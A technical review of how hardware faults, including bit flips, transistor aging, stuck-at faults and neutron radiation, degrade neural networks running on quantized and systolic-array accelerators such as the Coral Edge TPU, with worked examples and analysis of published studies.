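A flipped bit can still produce a huge value in a quantized network, because the scales are often 32-bit floating-point numbers. One scale may apply to a whole channel or layer. If the top exponent bit of a scale of 0.05 flips, the scale becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Simulations can miss this danger. Ma and Bloom, for example, assumed that the scales were protected. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, a study of deliberate attacks, Gongye and Fei note that earlier work focused mainly on weights.

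For transient faults, 8-bit integers are usually safer than floating-point numbers, provided the network stays accurate. But a permanent fault can make even an 8-bit network much less accurate. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) simulated single stuck-at faults in the multiplier of a small processor in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*. The accuracy of 8-bit networks at sorting pictures into ten classes fell by about 73 percentage points on average, because the same damaged circuit performed every multiplication in their convolutional layers.

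## How aged or damaged circuits corrupt every inference

A slow or broken multiplier takes part in every inference for as long as the chip is in use, whereas a flipped bit lasts only until software or the chip overwrites it. Even if the multiplier gets only some multiplications wrong, it can therefore permanently lower a network's accuracy.

### Why late signals cause large errors

Once aging has used up the timing guardband, the highest bits of a result are the most likely to arrive late, because carries reach them last. Suppose that a simple adder has to add 127 and 1:

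01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000 (128 as an unsigned number).

The carry has to pass through seven positions before the top bit can change from 0 to 1. If only this last step is late, the circuit captures 00000000, and the result is 0 instead of 128. Adding 64 and 1 produces no carry, so the same slow circuit gives the correct sum. Faster adders shorten the carry's path, but their top bits still tend to have the longest delays. A circuit that is slightly too slow therefore makes rare but large errors.

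*CREATE* (2026), a study of neural networks that control robots, simulated a 22-nanometre systolic array with 8-bit multipliers and lowered its supply voltage, which delays signals much as aging does. As the voltage fell, the high bits had frequent, large errors, while errors in the low bits stayed within the normal range of the data. This pattern matches earlier measurements on real chips.

One large error in a running sum usually outweighs all the correct products. A wrong top bit in a 16-bit product shifts the sum by 32,768, while most products of 8-bit weights and activations are far smaller. When the chip converts the sum back to 8 bits, the result is often the largest value the format allows, or zero after ReLU.

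Long sums also give errors many chances to occur. At the rate of one error in a thousand multiplications that Salamin and colleagues simulated for a 20 mV threshold shift, and if errors are independent, the chance that a sum of 144 products contains at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 13%.

A layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32 activations would then have about 2,200 wrong values out of 16,384, compared with one if a particle disturbed a single multiplication. The next layer would add its own errors.

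To estimate the effect on whole networks, the team randomly flipped the top two bits of multiplication results in three ResNets, a family of image classifiers. Accuracy became unacceptable at about five flips per 10,000 multiplications, and it fell faster in deeper networks. The researchers used random flips because simulating every gate for a single inference of a large network takes hours.

### A network simulated gate by gate

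In June 2026, Sarmadi and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing a very small network. It reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has four fully connected layers with 30, 30, 10 and 10 neurons. Each neuron has its own multiply-accumulate unit and uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers, with ten bits before the binary point and six after. The whole network takes 1,323,232 logic cells in 14-nanometre technology.

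The researchers calculated the delay of each cell at 21 aging levels and two supply voltages, then ran 500 images through the simulated circuit. They set the clock period to 0.185 nanoseconds (ns) at 0.8 V and 0.305 ns at 0.6 V, the shortest the circuit could support when new, and added no guardband.

At 0.8 V, accuracy fell by 30% at the 30% aging level and by up to 70% at the 35% level. At 0.6 V, it fell by 55% at the 20% level, which the paper's introduction and conclusion round to 50%. The earlier drop at 0.6 V is consistent with transistor physics, since the same threshold shift slows a transistor more when the supply voltage is low.

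Each aging level is a stress duty cycle, so transistors at the 30% level have the threshold shift that results from being under stress 30% of the time. The 100% level, continuous stress, is the worst case. A chip at the 30% level has not necessarily used up 30% of its life, because the shift grows unevenly with both time and duty cycle, and heat speeds it up.

Duty cycles of 20 to 35% are not extreme. In *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a systolic array running a neural network and found that most cells along a typical critical path had duty cycles between 40 and 60%.

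Sarmadi and colleagues attribute the sudden collapse to errors that build up from layer to layer. The number of activations that differed from those of a new circuit generally rose with depth, but it dipped slightly between the second and third layers, where ReLU turned some wrong negative values into zeros. When the image showed a zero, the output neuron for "0" clearly had the highest score in a new circuit, but no longer did at 0.6 V and the 20% level.

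A slightly slower clock prevented most of the accuracy loss. At 0.8 V, lengthening the clock period by 2.7%, from 0.185 to 0.190 ns, kept accuracy stable almost to the end of life. At 0.6 V, lengthening it by 3.3%, to 0.315 ns, postponed the decline but did not prevent it.

This 2.7% margin is surprisingly small. Salamin and colleagues calculated that their multiply-accumulate unit would need a ten-year guardband of 23%, and *Automated Design Approximation to Overcome Circuit Aging* (2022) gives an average performance loss of 12.15% for a range of arithmetic circuits. All three studies assume a threshold voltage shift of about 50 mV after ten years. One difference is that Salamin and colleagues calculated the delay of the slowest path whether or not real data would use it, whereas Sarmadi and colleagues ran actual images. The 2.7% is therefore the margin that one small network needed for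 500 images, but a manufacturer has to choose a margin that works for every program a customer might run.

Sarmadi and colleagues also tried to make the network itself more tolerant by adding random noise during training. "Feature noise" changes the activations, and they matched its average and spread to the errors in the simulated aged circuit. At 0.8 V and the 45% level, it raised accuracy by about 52% over the original network. Combined with a clock period of 0.187 ns, 1.1% longer than the original, it preserved most of the accuracy up to nearly the 50% level.

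"Gradient noise" instead disturbs the weight updates during training. It helped above the 30% level at 0.8 V but made the network less accurate on a newer chip. Combining the two kinds of noise did not work at either voltage.

### Fewer bits or more voltage

Another approach is to simplify the aged multiplier's calculations. In 2021, Salamin and colleagues proposed storing the network in fewer and fewer bits as the chip ages. The multiplier still has 8-bit inputs, so software fills the unused positions with zeros. If both inputs have only six bits, with zeros at the top, their product is at most 63 × 63 = 3,969. The top four of its 16 bits are then always 0, so no carry has to reach them.

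For each threshold shift, the team looked for the mildest reduction that let the multiply-accumulate unit keep the clock speed of a new one. They then measured the accuracy of ten image classifiers at that precision:

| Threshold shift | Bits per activation | Bits per weight | Average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mV | 6 | 8 | 0.24% |
| 20 mV | 6 | 6 | 0.45% |
| 30 mV | 5 | 7 | 1.11% |
| 40 mV | 6 | 4 | 1.80% |
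| 50 mV (about ten years) | 5 | 4 | 2.96% |

The losses are relative to the 32-bit floating-point versions. At 50 mV, they ranged from 1.09% for VGG16, a large network, to 7.83% for SqueezeNet, which its designers had already compressed heavily. A guardband of 9% would allow the milder 5-bit and 7-bit setting even after ten years, with an average loss of 1.11%.

The method replaces large, unpredictable errors with small rounding errors that a developer can measure in advance. But these accuracy figures depend on the timing analysis being right and no late signals remaining. The device also has to track its aging and needs a new version of the network each time the precision drops.

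Chips can also compensate for aging by raising the supply voltage when a sensor detects that signals are arriving late. Xie and colleagues simulated this for a 256 × 256 array in 14-nanometre technology, with a clock period of 1.6 ns. Over ten years, the supply voltage rose in 10 mV steps from 0.90 to 1.02 V. This kept the circuit fast enough but aged it further, shifting the threshold voltage of the p-type transistors by 105 mV, compared with 73 mV at a constant 0.90 V.

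The team therefore proposed tolerating some timing errors before raising the voltage. They tested the idea on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model far too large for most embedded chips. They allowed an accuracy loss of 0.5%. Six of the nine kinds of calculation they examined never needed a voltage increase. Two others, which combine results at the end of a processing block, were so sensitive that the voltage still had to rise to 0.99 and 1.01 V. Average power fell by 14%.

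Some circuits detect a late result as it happens. According to *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026), such designs either replace the result with zero or repeat the calculation at a safer voltage. Zero is usually a good substitute because losing one product changes a long sum much less than an error in the top bit does.

### Memory cells that hold the same bit for years

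Aging also weakens the SRAM that supplies weights to the multipliers. Its cells wear unevenly because they cycle through the same bits for years. Hanif and Shafique calculated how this affects a cell's noise margin, the electrical disturbance it can withstand during a read without losing its bit. After seven years, a cell that held a 1 half the time has lost 10.82% of its margin, while one that always held the same bit has lost 26.12%.

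One remedy is to invert all the bits at every other write and invert them back when reading. This can fail when the chip loads the network in an even number of blocks. With 20 blocks, for example, the first block comes at writes 1, 21, 41 and so on. These are all odd, so the chip never inverts that block, and each cell keeps cycling through the same 20 bits.

DNN-Life, which Hanif and Shafique proposed in 2021, decides at random whether to invert the weights' bits on each write. One extra bit records the choice so that the chip can restore the weights. Random-bit generators may produce one value more often than the other, so the circuit also inverts the generator's output at regular intervals.

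In simulations of AlexNet with 32-bit floating-point weights, alternate inversion left 4% of cells with the worst level of wear. For a small digit-reading network on another accelerator, it left almost all cells substantially degraded. DNN-Life kept degradation close to the 10.8% minimum in every case. Its encoding circuit is about 50% larger than the one for alternate inversion, but a thirtieth the size of one that rotates the bits.

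The method works only when the chip rewrites its memory. A small network that stays in SRAM permanently would have to be reloaded from time to time. Hanif and Shafique calculated only noise margins, not how many predictions would be wrong. A smaller margin makes read errors more likely, especially at low voltage, but does not show how often they would occur.

### One stuck bit in a systolic array

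Some wear breaks a circuit instead of slowing it. For example, gate-oxide breakdown can leave a point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1. *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (2024) argues that measuring delays cannot reveal such failures, so the chip has to switch each signal and compare the result with a known answer. Factory defects and radiation damage can also leave a point stuck, and the cause makes no difference to the network's output.

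The following array has three rows and three columns of multiply-accumulate units, each with a fixed weight:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Each input enters a row from the left and moves right, while running sums move down the columns. For the inputs 2, 1 and 3, column B computes

2 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 3 × (−2) = 0.

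Now suppose bit 6 of the sum leaving the middle unit is stuck at 1. After two rows the sum should be 6 (00000110), but the next unit receives 70 (01000110). It subtracts 6 as usual, and the column outputs 64 instead of 0.

Stuck bits in other places cause different patterns of error. The next table shows the outputs of columns A, B and C for three sets of inputs when bit 6 is stuck at 1:

| Location of the stuck bit | Inputs 2, 1, 3 | Inputs 1, 3, 0 | Inputs 4, 0, 1 |
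|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11, 0, 1 | 0, 13, 4 | 14, 2, −7 |
| sum leaving the middle unit | 11, 64, 1 | 0, 77, 4 | 14, 66, −7 |
| weight in the middle unit | 11, 64, 1 | 0, 205, 4 | 14, 2, −7 |
| input leaving the top left unit | 11, 64, −127 | 0, 77, −124 | 14, 66, −135 |

When bit 6 of the running sum is stuck at 1, column B is 64 too high for all three sets of inputs. The fault would be harmless if the sum at that point were a small negative number, because bit 6 would already be 1. The error from a stuck weight bit grows with the input and is zero when the input is 0. A stuck bit in an input corrupts every column to the right.

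In a convolutional layer, a column usually computes one output channel, so the fault affects that channel at every position in every image. If the layer has more channels than the array has columns, each column computes several channels, and the fault affects all of them. In a 16-column array, a fault in the second column would affect channels 2, 18, 34 and 50 of a 64-channel layer.

This makes a single fault more serious in a small array. One unit out of 256 handles about 0.4% of the weights in such a layer, while one out of 65,536 handles about 0.0015%. The extreme case is a processor with only one multiplier, like the one in which Porsia and colleagues simulated stuck bits.

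### Four faulty units out of 65,536

In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of how much damage a few stuck bits can do. They simulated a 256 × 256 array in 45-nanometre technology, modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a data-centre accelerator. They placed stuck-at faults at random points inside the multiply-accumulate units, but not in the memories, which ECC can protect, or in the control circuits.

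Four faulty units, about 0.006% of the total, reduced the accuracy of a speech-recognition network trained on the TIMIT dataset from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected high-order bits, and the outputs became much too large.

The size of the network helps explain the result. Its middle layers have 2,000 neurons with 2,000 inputs each, so the array has to process each layer in blocks. Each column computes about eight of a layer's neurons, and each neuron's sum takes about eight passes through the column, so one stuck bit can add its error to the same sum about eight times. Four faulty columns directly affect only about 31 neurons per layer, or 1.6%, but every neuron in the next layer uses those neurons' outputs.

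Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues later examined single stuck bits more systematically in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024). They simulated four networks on arrays from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 units, using three floating-point formats. Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most harm. Exponent bits stuck at 0 mostly increased the error by less than 1%, because the highest exponent bits of normal weights and activations are already 0. Most stuck bits in the fraction also had little effect.

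These results confirm that a single stuck bit can ruin a network, but that many such faults do not. They cannot replace tests of 8-bit integer arrays, which are more common in embedded accelerators and have no exponent bits.

### Bypassing, retraining and working around the damage

Zhang and colleagues' first remedy is to bypass each faulty unit with an added wire that carries the running sum around it, which leaves the unit's product out of the sum. The wiring increases the circuit's area by about 9%. Loading a weight of 0 into the faulty unit is not enough, because its output can still be wrong. In the example above, the middle unit's product is 0 for the inputs 4, 0 and 1, but its stuck output bit still makes the column's sum 64 too high.

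Bypassing alone preserved almost all accuracy for digit and speech recognition with up to 25% of the units faulty. AlexNet lost much more accuracy. In its convolutional layers, each bypassed unit removes all the weights that connect one input channel to one output channel.

The second remedy is to retrain the network after bypassing, keeping the lost weights at 0 so that the others can compensate. With half of all units faulty, retraining reduced the loss to about 0.1% for speech recognition and 8% for AlexNet. Retraining AlexNet took up to an hour per chip, or 12 minutes with fewer training rounds.

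Each damaged chip needs its own network, which is the harder problem for embedded products. *eFAT* (2023) reduces the retraining by estimating how much each chip needs and deciding when several chips can share a network trained for their combined faults. Zhang and colleagues assumed that factory tests had already located the faulty units, but a device that wears out in use has to locate them itself. *FLARE* (2026) uses specially chosen inputs to determine which unit in an array is faulty and how large its error is.

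Owners of commercial chips cannot add bypass wires, so Ait Alama and colleagues looked for ways to keep using the faulty unit. One method rescales the data so that the stuck bit already has the right value. For example, in integer arithmetic, an input bit 6 that is stuck at 0 does no harm if software halves all the inputs to keep them below 64 and then doubles the result. Other methods reorder the weights or retrain the network with the fault included. Accuracy returned to or near its original level, and inference took 17.8% longer on average. The methods handle only one stuck bit at a time and only some types of fault.

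### Do shipped chips fail this way?

All the accuracy losses described so far come from simulations. The losses caused by slow signals also depend on circuits with little or no guardband. Sarmadi and colleagues' digit-reading circuit runs at 5.4 GHz, whereas the Edge TPU's top speed is 500 MHz. The stuck-at studies chose the number and location of faults instead of predicting them from wear. Zhang and colleagues focused on manufacturing defects and left aging for future work.

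The aging models are uncertain. Salamin and colleagues expect the threshold voltage to shift by 50 mV after ten years in 14-nanometre transistors, while Xie and colleagues calculate a shift of 73 mV for p-type transistors of the same generation at a constant 0.90 V. The 73 mV figure includes the effects of hot carrier injection and the transistors' own heat.

Measurements on real chips suggest that the guardband can be large. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) ran five 8-bit image classifiers on three identical boards with 16-nanometre FPGAs. They lowered the supply voltage from its normal 850 mV, and the networks made no additional mistakes until it fell below about 570 mV, so the guardband was 33% of the normal voltage. Below that point accuracy fell rapidly, and the chips crashed at about 535 mV. Slowing the clock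 prevented the loss of accuracy.

A transistor's speed depends mainly on the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage, so raising the threshold by 50 mV has roughly the same effect as lowering the supply by 50 mV. The boards tolerated a drop of 280 mV, more than five times as much. Part of that margin is needed to cover hot days, unstable power supplies and slower individual chips, so not all of it is available for aging.

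Lowering the voltage to save energy removes this protection. If an engineer set a new board to 570 mV, a later shift of 50 mV would make it behave like a new board at 520 mV, which is below the crash point. The boards' minimum safe voltages varied by 31 mV, so a setting tested on one board may already be too low for another.

The largest measurement on chips aged in normal service comes from the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL*, tested 298 commercial 40-nanometre FPGAs that had worked in the accelerator tunnel since 2017. They programmed 100 ring oscillators into each chip. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters that never settles, so it switches back and forth as fast as its transistors allow:

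frequency = 1 ÷ (2 × number of inverters × delay of each inverter).

At most locations on the chip, the used FPGAs were 3 to 5% slower than seven spares kept in storage. But nobody had measured the used chips when they were new, and chips of the same type differ considerably. Chips in areas with more radiation also tended to be slower, so absorbed dose may account for part of the difference.

A second study, *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024), removed the doubt about the starting point by following the same 298 chips over time. The chips slowed by a median of 0.064% over 280 days of operation. At a constant pace, that would add up to only about 0.6% in seven years, but wear is fastest at the beginning. If the slowdown grows with the sixth root of time, as in the aging formula given earlier, an increase of 0.064% after seven years implies a total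 of about 3.7%. This agrees with the comparison with the spares, though the agreement depends on the assumed exponent.

Some oscillators became faster, possibly because new software had moved the workload elsewhere and allowed their transistors to recover. Heat and high voltage cause a similar slowdown much sooner. In *NonSense* (2026), a study of sensors that detect tampering, an oscillator on a commercial FPGA slowed by about 2.6% in 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above the normal voltage.

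*Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (Lanzieri, Kral and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-test that finds the highest clock speed at which a microcontroller runs a program without errors. The researchers tried it on eight chips made in 130-nanometre technology and rated for 72 MHz. Heating the chips from 20 to 80 °C, instead of aging them, lowered their maximum speed by up to 13.79%. That is more than the slowdown measured after seven years at the XFEL, though on a different kind of chip. A device with enough timing margin to work in hot conditions may therefore age for years without showing errors, as long as it stays cool.

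The same experiment shows how a network might fail once the margin is gone. As the clock speed rose, a test of the processor's basic functions gave correct results until the chip stopped working. But a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, began to give wrong results at speeds where the chip could still run. An aged microcontroller might likewise make silent errors before it crashes.

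Physical damage can use up a commercial microcontroller's guardband. Lanzieri and colleagues cite an experiment by Diggins and others in which microcontrollers that had absorbed enough radiation only worked at slower than normal clock speeds. Total ionizing dose caused the slowdown, and, like years of use, it shifts the transistors' threshold voltage.

None of these experiments ran a neural network on an aged chip at its rated voltage and clock speed. Salami and colleagues measured predictions on boards they had not aged, and the XFEL studies of aged chips did not measure predictions. Lanzieri and colleagues plan to extend their self-test to microcontrollers that have actually aged.

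## Beam tests of neural-network accelerators

Radiation faults are easier to measure than wear, because a particle beam can give a chip millions of years' worth of natural exposure within days. Several teams have run neural networks on commercial accelerators in such beams. Image classifiers usually still gave the right answer when a particle corrupted their output. Some object detectors and simulated robots did much worse.

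### How a test isolates the accelerator

An accelerator needs a host computer to send it inputs and collect its outputs. If the beam hit both, researchers could not tell which had failed. Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, describe the usual solution. They put only Google's Coral USB accelerator, which contains an Edge TPU, in the beam. The host, a Raspberry Pi 4, was outside the beam, connected by a two-metre cable. They did most of the work at ChipIR, a beamline at the British neutron source ISIS whose neutrons have a similar mix of energies to those in the atmosphere.

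Before the test, the researchers run each program without radiation and save its outputs. The same input should always give an identical output, so any later difference must be an error. During irradiation, the host computer repeatedly sends the same inputs, compares each output with the saved one and records every difference as silent data corruption. If no output arrives in time, the host records a crash or hang.

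A device in the field has no saved answer to compare its output with. ISIS notes that silent hardware errors are very hard to diagnose in machine learning because the outputs are probabilities. If a camera's confidence score for "dog" drops from 90% to 86%, the cause could be a flipped bit or a blurred picture.

To calculate a cross section, researchers count only the neutrons that arrive while the chip is computing. They also keep the flux low enough that two neutrons rarely disturb the same run. The 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the measured rate if they collect 100 errors, and about 60% if they collect ten.

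The results cover only the component in the beam. In a real product, neutrons also strike the host and its memory, causing failures that this kind of test does not measure.

### Errors in a single convolution

Rech Junior and colleagues irradiated the Coral at ChipIR for more than 241 hours, to a fluence of 3.41 × 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre. A chip at sea level would take about 30 million years to receive the same fluence. The team ran 16 programs, some complete networks and others single convolutions.

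The single convolutions were either standard or depthwise. A standard convolution applied one 40 × 40 filter to a square grid of numbers. A depthwise convolution applied a 20 × 20 filter separately to each of three input channels, like the colours of a picture. Larger inputs led to more silent corruption, with the cross section for standard convolutions rising from 0.53 × 10⁻⁹ cm² with a 500 × 500 input to 1.06 × 10⁻⁹ cm² with a 1,250 × 1,250 input. On average, depthwise convolutions had 2.8 times the cross section of standard ones of the same size. The researchers attribute both differences to how much of the chip is in use. Crashes and hangs did not increase steadily with size, probably because they often start in circuits that every program uses.

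The team also recorded which values in each corrupted output were wrong. Only one value was wrong in 52 to 74% of corrupted outputs, depending on the program. In the rest, the wrong values most often formed rectangular blocks, less often had no regular arrangement, and least often formed a line along one row or column.

These shapes suggest where the neutron struck, although nobody could see inside the chip. A flipped bit in one running sum makes one output wrong. A wrong input value enters every sum whose filter covers it, so it can produce a block of wrong outputs. A wrong value that travels along a row or column of the systolic array can produce a line of them. Graphics processors more often have several wrong values at once.

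In 91% of corrupted outputs, the wrong value was off by one, for example 79 or 81 instead of 80. Larger errors were powers of two, as a single flipped bit would cause.

The errors of one more likely came from a neutron disturbing an earlier step in the calculation than from flips in finished outputs. A particle is equally likely to hit any of the eight bits in an output, so only about one flip in eight would change the lowest bit. A single flip also cannot turn 80 (01010000) into 79 (01001111), because five bits differ. In the earlier steps, a 40 × 40 filter adds up 1,600 products, and the chip then divides the sum by a large number to fit it into eight bits. The division also shrinks any error in a single product, which may then be just large enough to push the result across a rounding boundary and change the output by one.

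### Complete networks on the Coral

The complete networks had much higher error rates than the single convolutions. Rech Junior and colleagues tested two classifiers, which assign a picture to one of 1,000 classes, and two detectors, which locate objects from 90 classes. They counted a detector's error as critical if it changed the number or class of detected objects, or moved a box so far that it overlapped the correct one by less than half.

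For the detector MobileDet, the measured cross section translates into a sea-level rate as follows:

54.85 × 10⁻⁹ cm² × 13 neutrons per cm² per hour × 10⁹ hours ≈ 713 FIT of silent corruption

713 × 0.0473 ≈ 34 FIT of critical corruption.

The same calculation for all four networks gives:

| Network | Task | Cross section for silent corruption (10⁻⁹ cm²) | Silent corruption | Critical share | Critical corruption | Crashes and hangs |
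|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | classification | 18.10 | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.14 FIT | 8.1 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | classification | 16.81 | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.24 FIT | 7.3 FIT |
| MobileNet v2 | detection | 55.09 | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 4.9 FIT | 6.0 FIT |
| MobileDet | detection | 54.85 | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT | 7.8 FIT |

The ResNet-50 row uses the value from the paper's chart. The paper's text instead gives a cross section of about 19 × 10⁻⁹ cm² and a rate of about 270 FIT, but that cross section would give a rate of about 247 FIT (19 × 13).

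Detectors had about three times as many silent errors as classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the detectors' more complicated output, especially the position values, which are sensitive to small errors.

MobileDet and MobileNet v2 had almost the same rate of silent corruption, but an error was about seven times as likely to be critical in MobileDet. The team attributes this to MobileDet having half as many output values, so each one matters more. That would account for only a factor of about two, so something else in the network's design probably contributes.

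For the two classifiers, crashes and hangs were far more common than wrong classifications, so a watchdog would catch most of these failures. MobileDet had about four critical errors, which a watchdog would miss, for every crash or hang. A million cameras running MobileDet continuously at sea level would produce about six critical errors a week.

The small percentages are less certain than the large ones. If the researchers divided the beam time evenly among their programs, Inception would have had about 3,900 silent errors, of which only two or three (0.06%) would have been critical. MobileDet would have had more than 500 critical errors, enough for a reliable estimate.

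Rech Junior and colleagues also retrained MobileNet v2 to recognize fewer kinds of object. With 14 classes instead of 90, its cross section fell by about 40%, to between 31 and 33 × 10⁻⁹ cm². With only two classes, both pets, it fell by about 15%. Fewer classes may help, but the number of classes alone cannot explain these results, because the two-class version improved less than the 14-class version. Transfer learning, which starts from an already trained network, made no consistent difference.

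The NeuroShield, a small accelerator board for Arduino computers, is one of the few comparable devices tested earlier. Rech Junior and colleagues cite neutron and proton experiments in which its error rate exceeded roughly 100 FIT. In those experiments too, most errors did not change the network's decision.

### Slow neutrons and dead devices

Thermal neutrons affected the Coral much less than fast neutrons did. At EMMA, another ISIS beamline, the cross section for silent corruption was 2.34 × 10⁻⁹ cm² for MobileDet and 1.53 × 10⁻⁹ cm² for MobileNet v2, which is 23 and 36 times smaller than with fast neutrons. If the Coral received equal numbers of both, thermal neutrons would add 3 to 4% to its rate of silent errors. The actual increase depends on the chip's surroundings. Other chips could give different results because they may contain different amounts of boron-10, which manufacturers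 rarely disclose.

Single convolutions produced too few errors at EMMA, so the team moved to TENIS, a beamline at a research reactor in Grenoble with about 800 times the flux. At the centre of that beam, the accelerators failed permanently after a few hours. The researchers suspected total ionizing dose from gamma rays and placed the next devices about three centimetres to the side, where the neutron flux was about 140 times lower.

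The paper seems to contradict itself on dose. It attributes the permanent device failures to dose but later reports no dose effects during the experiments, which makes sense only for the runs at the edge of the beam. It estimates the dose rate at 1,000 "Gv" per hour from neutrons and 250 from gamma rays. "Gv" is presumably a misprint for Gy, the symbol for the gray (1 gray is 100 rad).

In a NASA experiment reported in *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022) exposed Coral modules to gamma rays in steps. All worked normally up to 25,000 rad, but after 30,000 rad the six powered modules could no longer communicate over USB. At the dose rate estimated for TENIS, a device would absorb 30,000 rad in about 14 minutes, or in 72 minutes counting only gamma rays. Dose is therefore a plausible cause of the failures there. But the devices at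 TENIS survived for hours, so either the estimate is too high or neutrons do less damage per rad than gamma rays do.

Unpowered Coral modules survived 60,000 rad in the NASA experiment and failed at 75,000. The team also tested Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, which contains the Myriad X vision chip. All six powered sticks failed by 25,000 rad, again because they lost their USB connection. Neither product's networks became less accurate before the connection failed. Casey and colleagues attributed the Intel stick's failures to its USB controller rather than the Myriad X.

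### Vision transformers

The networks in the 2022 test were all convolutional. A vision transformer instead divides a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a step called patch embedding. Units called attention heads then calculate how strongly each patch relates to every other patch. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) ran six vision transformers and smaller pieces of them at ChipIR.

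The number of attention heads seemed to affect the error rate more than their size did. A single head with an internal size of 128 had about the same error rate as one with a size of 256, but a block of 16 heads of size 256 had 2.5 times the rate of a block of eight heads of size 128. Because size had made little difference for single heads, the team attributed the increase to the number of heads. They did not run a block of 16 heads of size 128, which would have tested this directly.

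Complete networks showed the same tendency. ViT-16, with 16 heads, had 5.3 times the error rate of ViT-8, with eight, although the two networks also divide the picture into patches of different sizes. ViT-16 classified 97% of pictures correctly, compared with 93% for ViT-8. Three networks from the EfficientFormer family had error rates close to ViT-16's with only eight heads each, so the number of heads is a poor guide for comparing different designs. Within that family, the largest network was 2.6 times the size of the smallest but had a similar error rate.

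Coelho and colleagues then investigated which part of a transformer causes wrong classifications. The Coral does not expose a network's intermediate results, so they ran four parts as separate programs in the beam and saved the corrupted outputs. Outside the beam, they inserted these beam-induced errors at the matching points of the complete network and recorded the predicted class.

Full transformer layers, which contain the attention heads, had the highest error rate, but their errors rarely changed the predicted class. Errors in patch embedding changed the prediction in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16. Patch embedding comes first, so its errors pass through all later layers. It is also the only one of the four parts without a residual connection to carry correct data past an error.

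Overlapping patches may reduce errors. CCT, the network with the lowest error rate, uses convolutions for patch embedding, so each patch also contains some information from its neighbours. ViT-8 has the same number of heads but 1.7 times CCT's rate of silent corruption. In all six complete networks, critical errors were rare, and when one occurred, the correct class was still among the top five.

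The paper equates the total exposure with "more than 258 billion years" at natural levels, and ISIS's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* repeats this figure. The unit should be hours:

266 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.5 million neutrons per cm² per second ≈ 3.35 × 10¹² neutrons per cm²

3.35 × 10¹² ÷ 13 per hour ≈ 258 billion hours ≈ 29 million years.

That is about the same exposure as in the 2022 test.

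### Robots that fall over

In *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a neutron disturbs a network that controls a robot. A robot's next position depends on all its earlier movements, whereas a classifier processes each picture separately. The networks they tested were reinforcement learning policies, which have learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The Coral ran the policy in the beam at ChipIR. The Raspberry Pi outside the beam simulated the robot, applied each action and sent the new joint positions and speeds back to the Coral.

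The four simulated robots were a hopping leg, a pair of walking legs, a humanoid and the "Half Cheetah", which is a two-dimensional model of a running animal with one front and one hind leg. Each had to travel as far as possible in a straight line within a fixed number of steps.

When silent corruption occurred, the humanoid failed to complete its steps in 83% of cases and the walking legs in 82%, nearly always because they fell. The Half Cheetah always completed its steps, but usually with the wrong speed or final position. In 80% of its critical errors, it still covered more than 95% of the expected distance. It cannot fall sideways in the simulation, so a real four-legged robot might do worse. The paper's conclusion contradicts these results by listing the Half Cheetah among the robots that fall in more than 80% of cases. The percentages are probably based on a few dozen errors per robot,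 and even fewer for the hopping leg.

Bodmann and colleagues conclude that feedback does not protect the robot, even though the policy sees the new position at each step and can correct a wrong movement. Their setup suggests another possible reason for the falls. The policy's weights stay in the Coral's memory from step to step, so a flipped weight would corrupt every later action as well. Feedback can compensate for a single disturbance more easily than for a controller that stays faulty.

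The Half Cheetah policy had the highest error rate, 176 FIT at sea level. The team describes this as "up to 18 times" the limit of 10 FIT in the car safety standard ISO 26262. But that limit covers only violations of a safety goal, whereas the 176 FIT consist of 114 FIT of silent corruption and 62 FIT of crashes and hangs, some of which would be harmless. The result shows that such a robot needs additional protection, but not that it would cause 18 times as many accidents as the standard allows.

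### Fusion neutrons, protons and heavy ions

ChipIR imitates the neutrons at ground level, but other teams have exposed the same accelerator to different particles. In *Evaluating the Effect of 14 MeV Neutrons on Google Coral EdgeAI*, Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues (2024) used neutrons of a single energy, 14 MeV, which deuterium-tritium fusion produces. They ran two image classifiers of different sizes and a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Larger and more complex networks had higher cross sections for silent errors, but none of the errors changed a class or seriously distorted a segmentation.

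This agrees with the ChipIR results. At the critical shares Rech Junior and colleagues measured for classifiers, one would expect only one wrong class in about 900 to 1,700 silent errors. Gabrisch and colleagues also observed rarer hardware errors, some of which could make the device fail completely.

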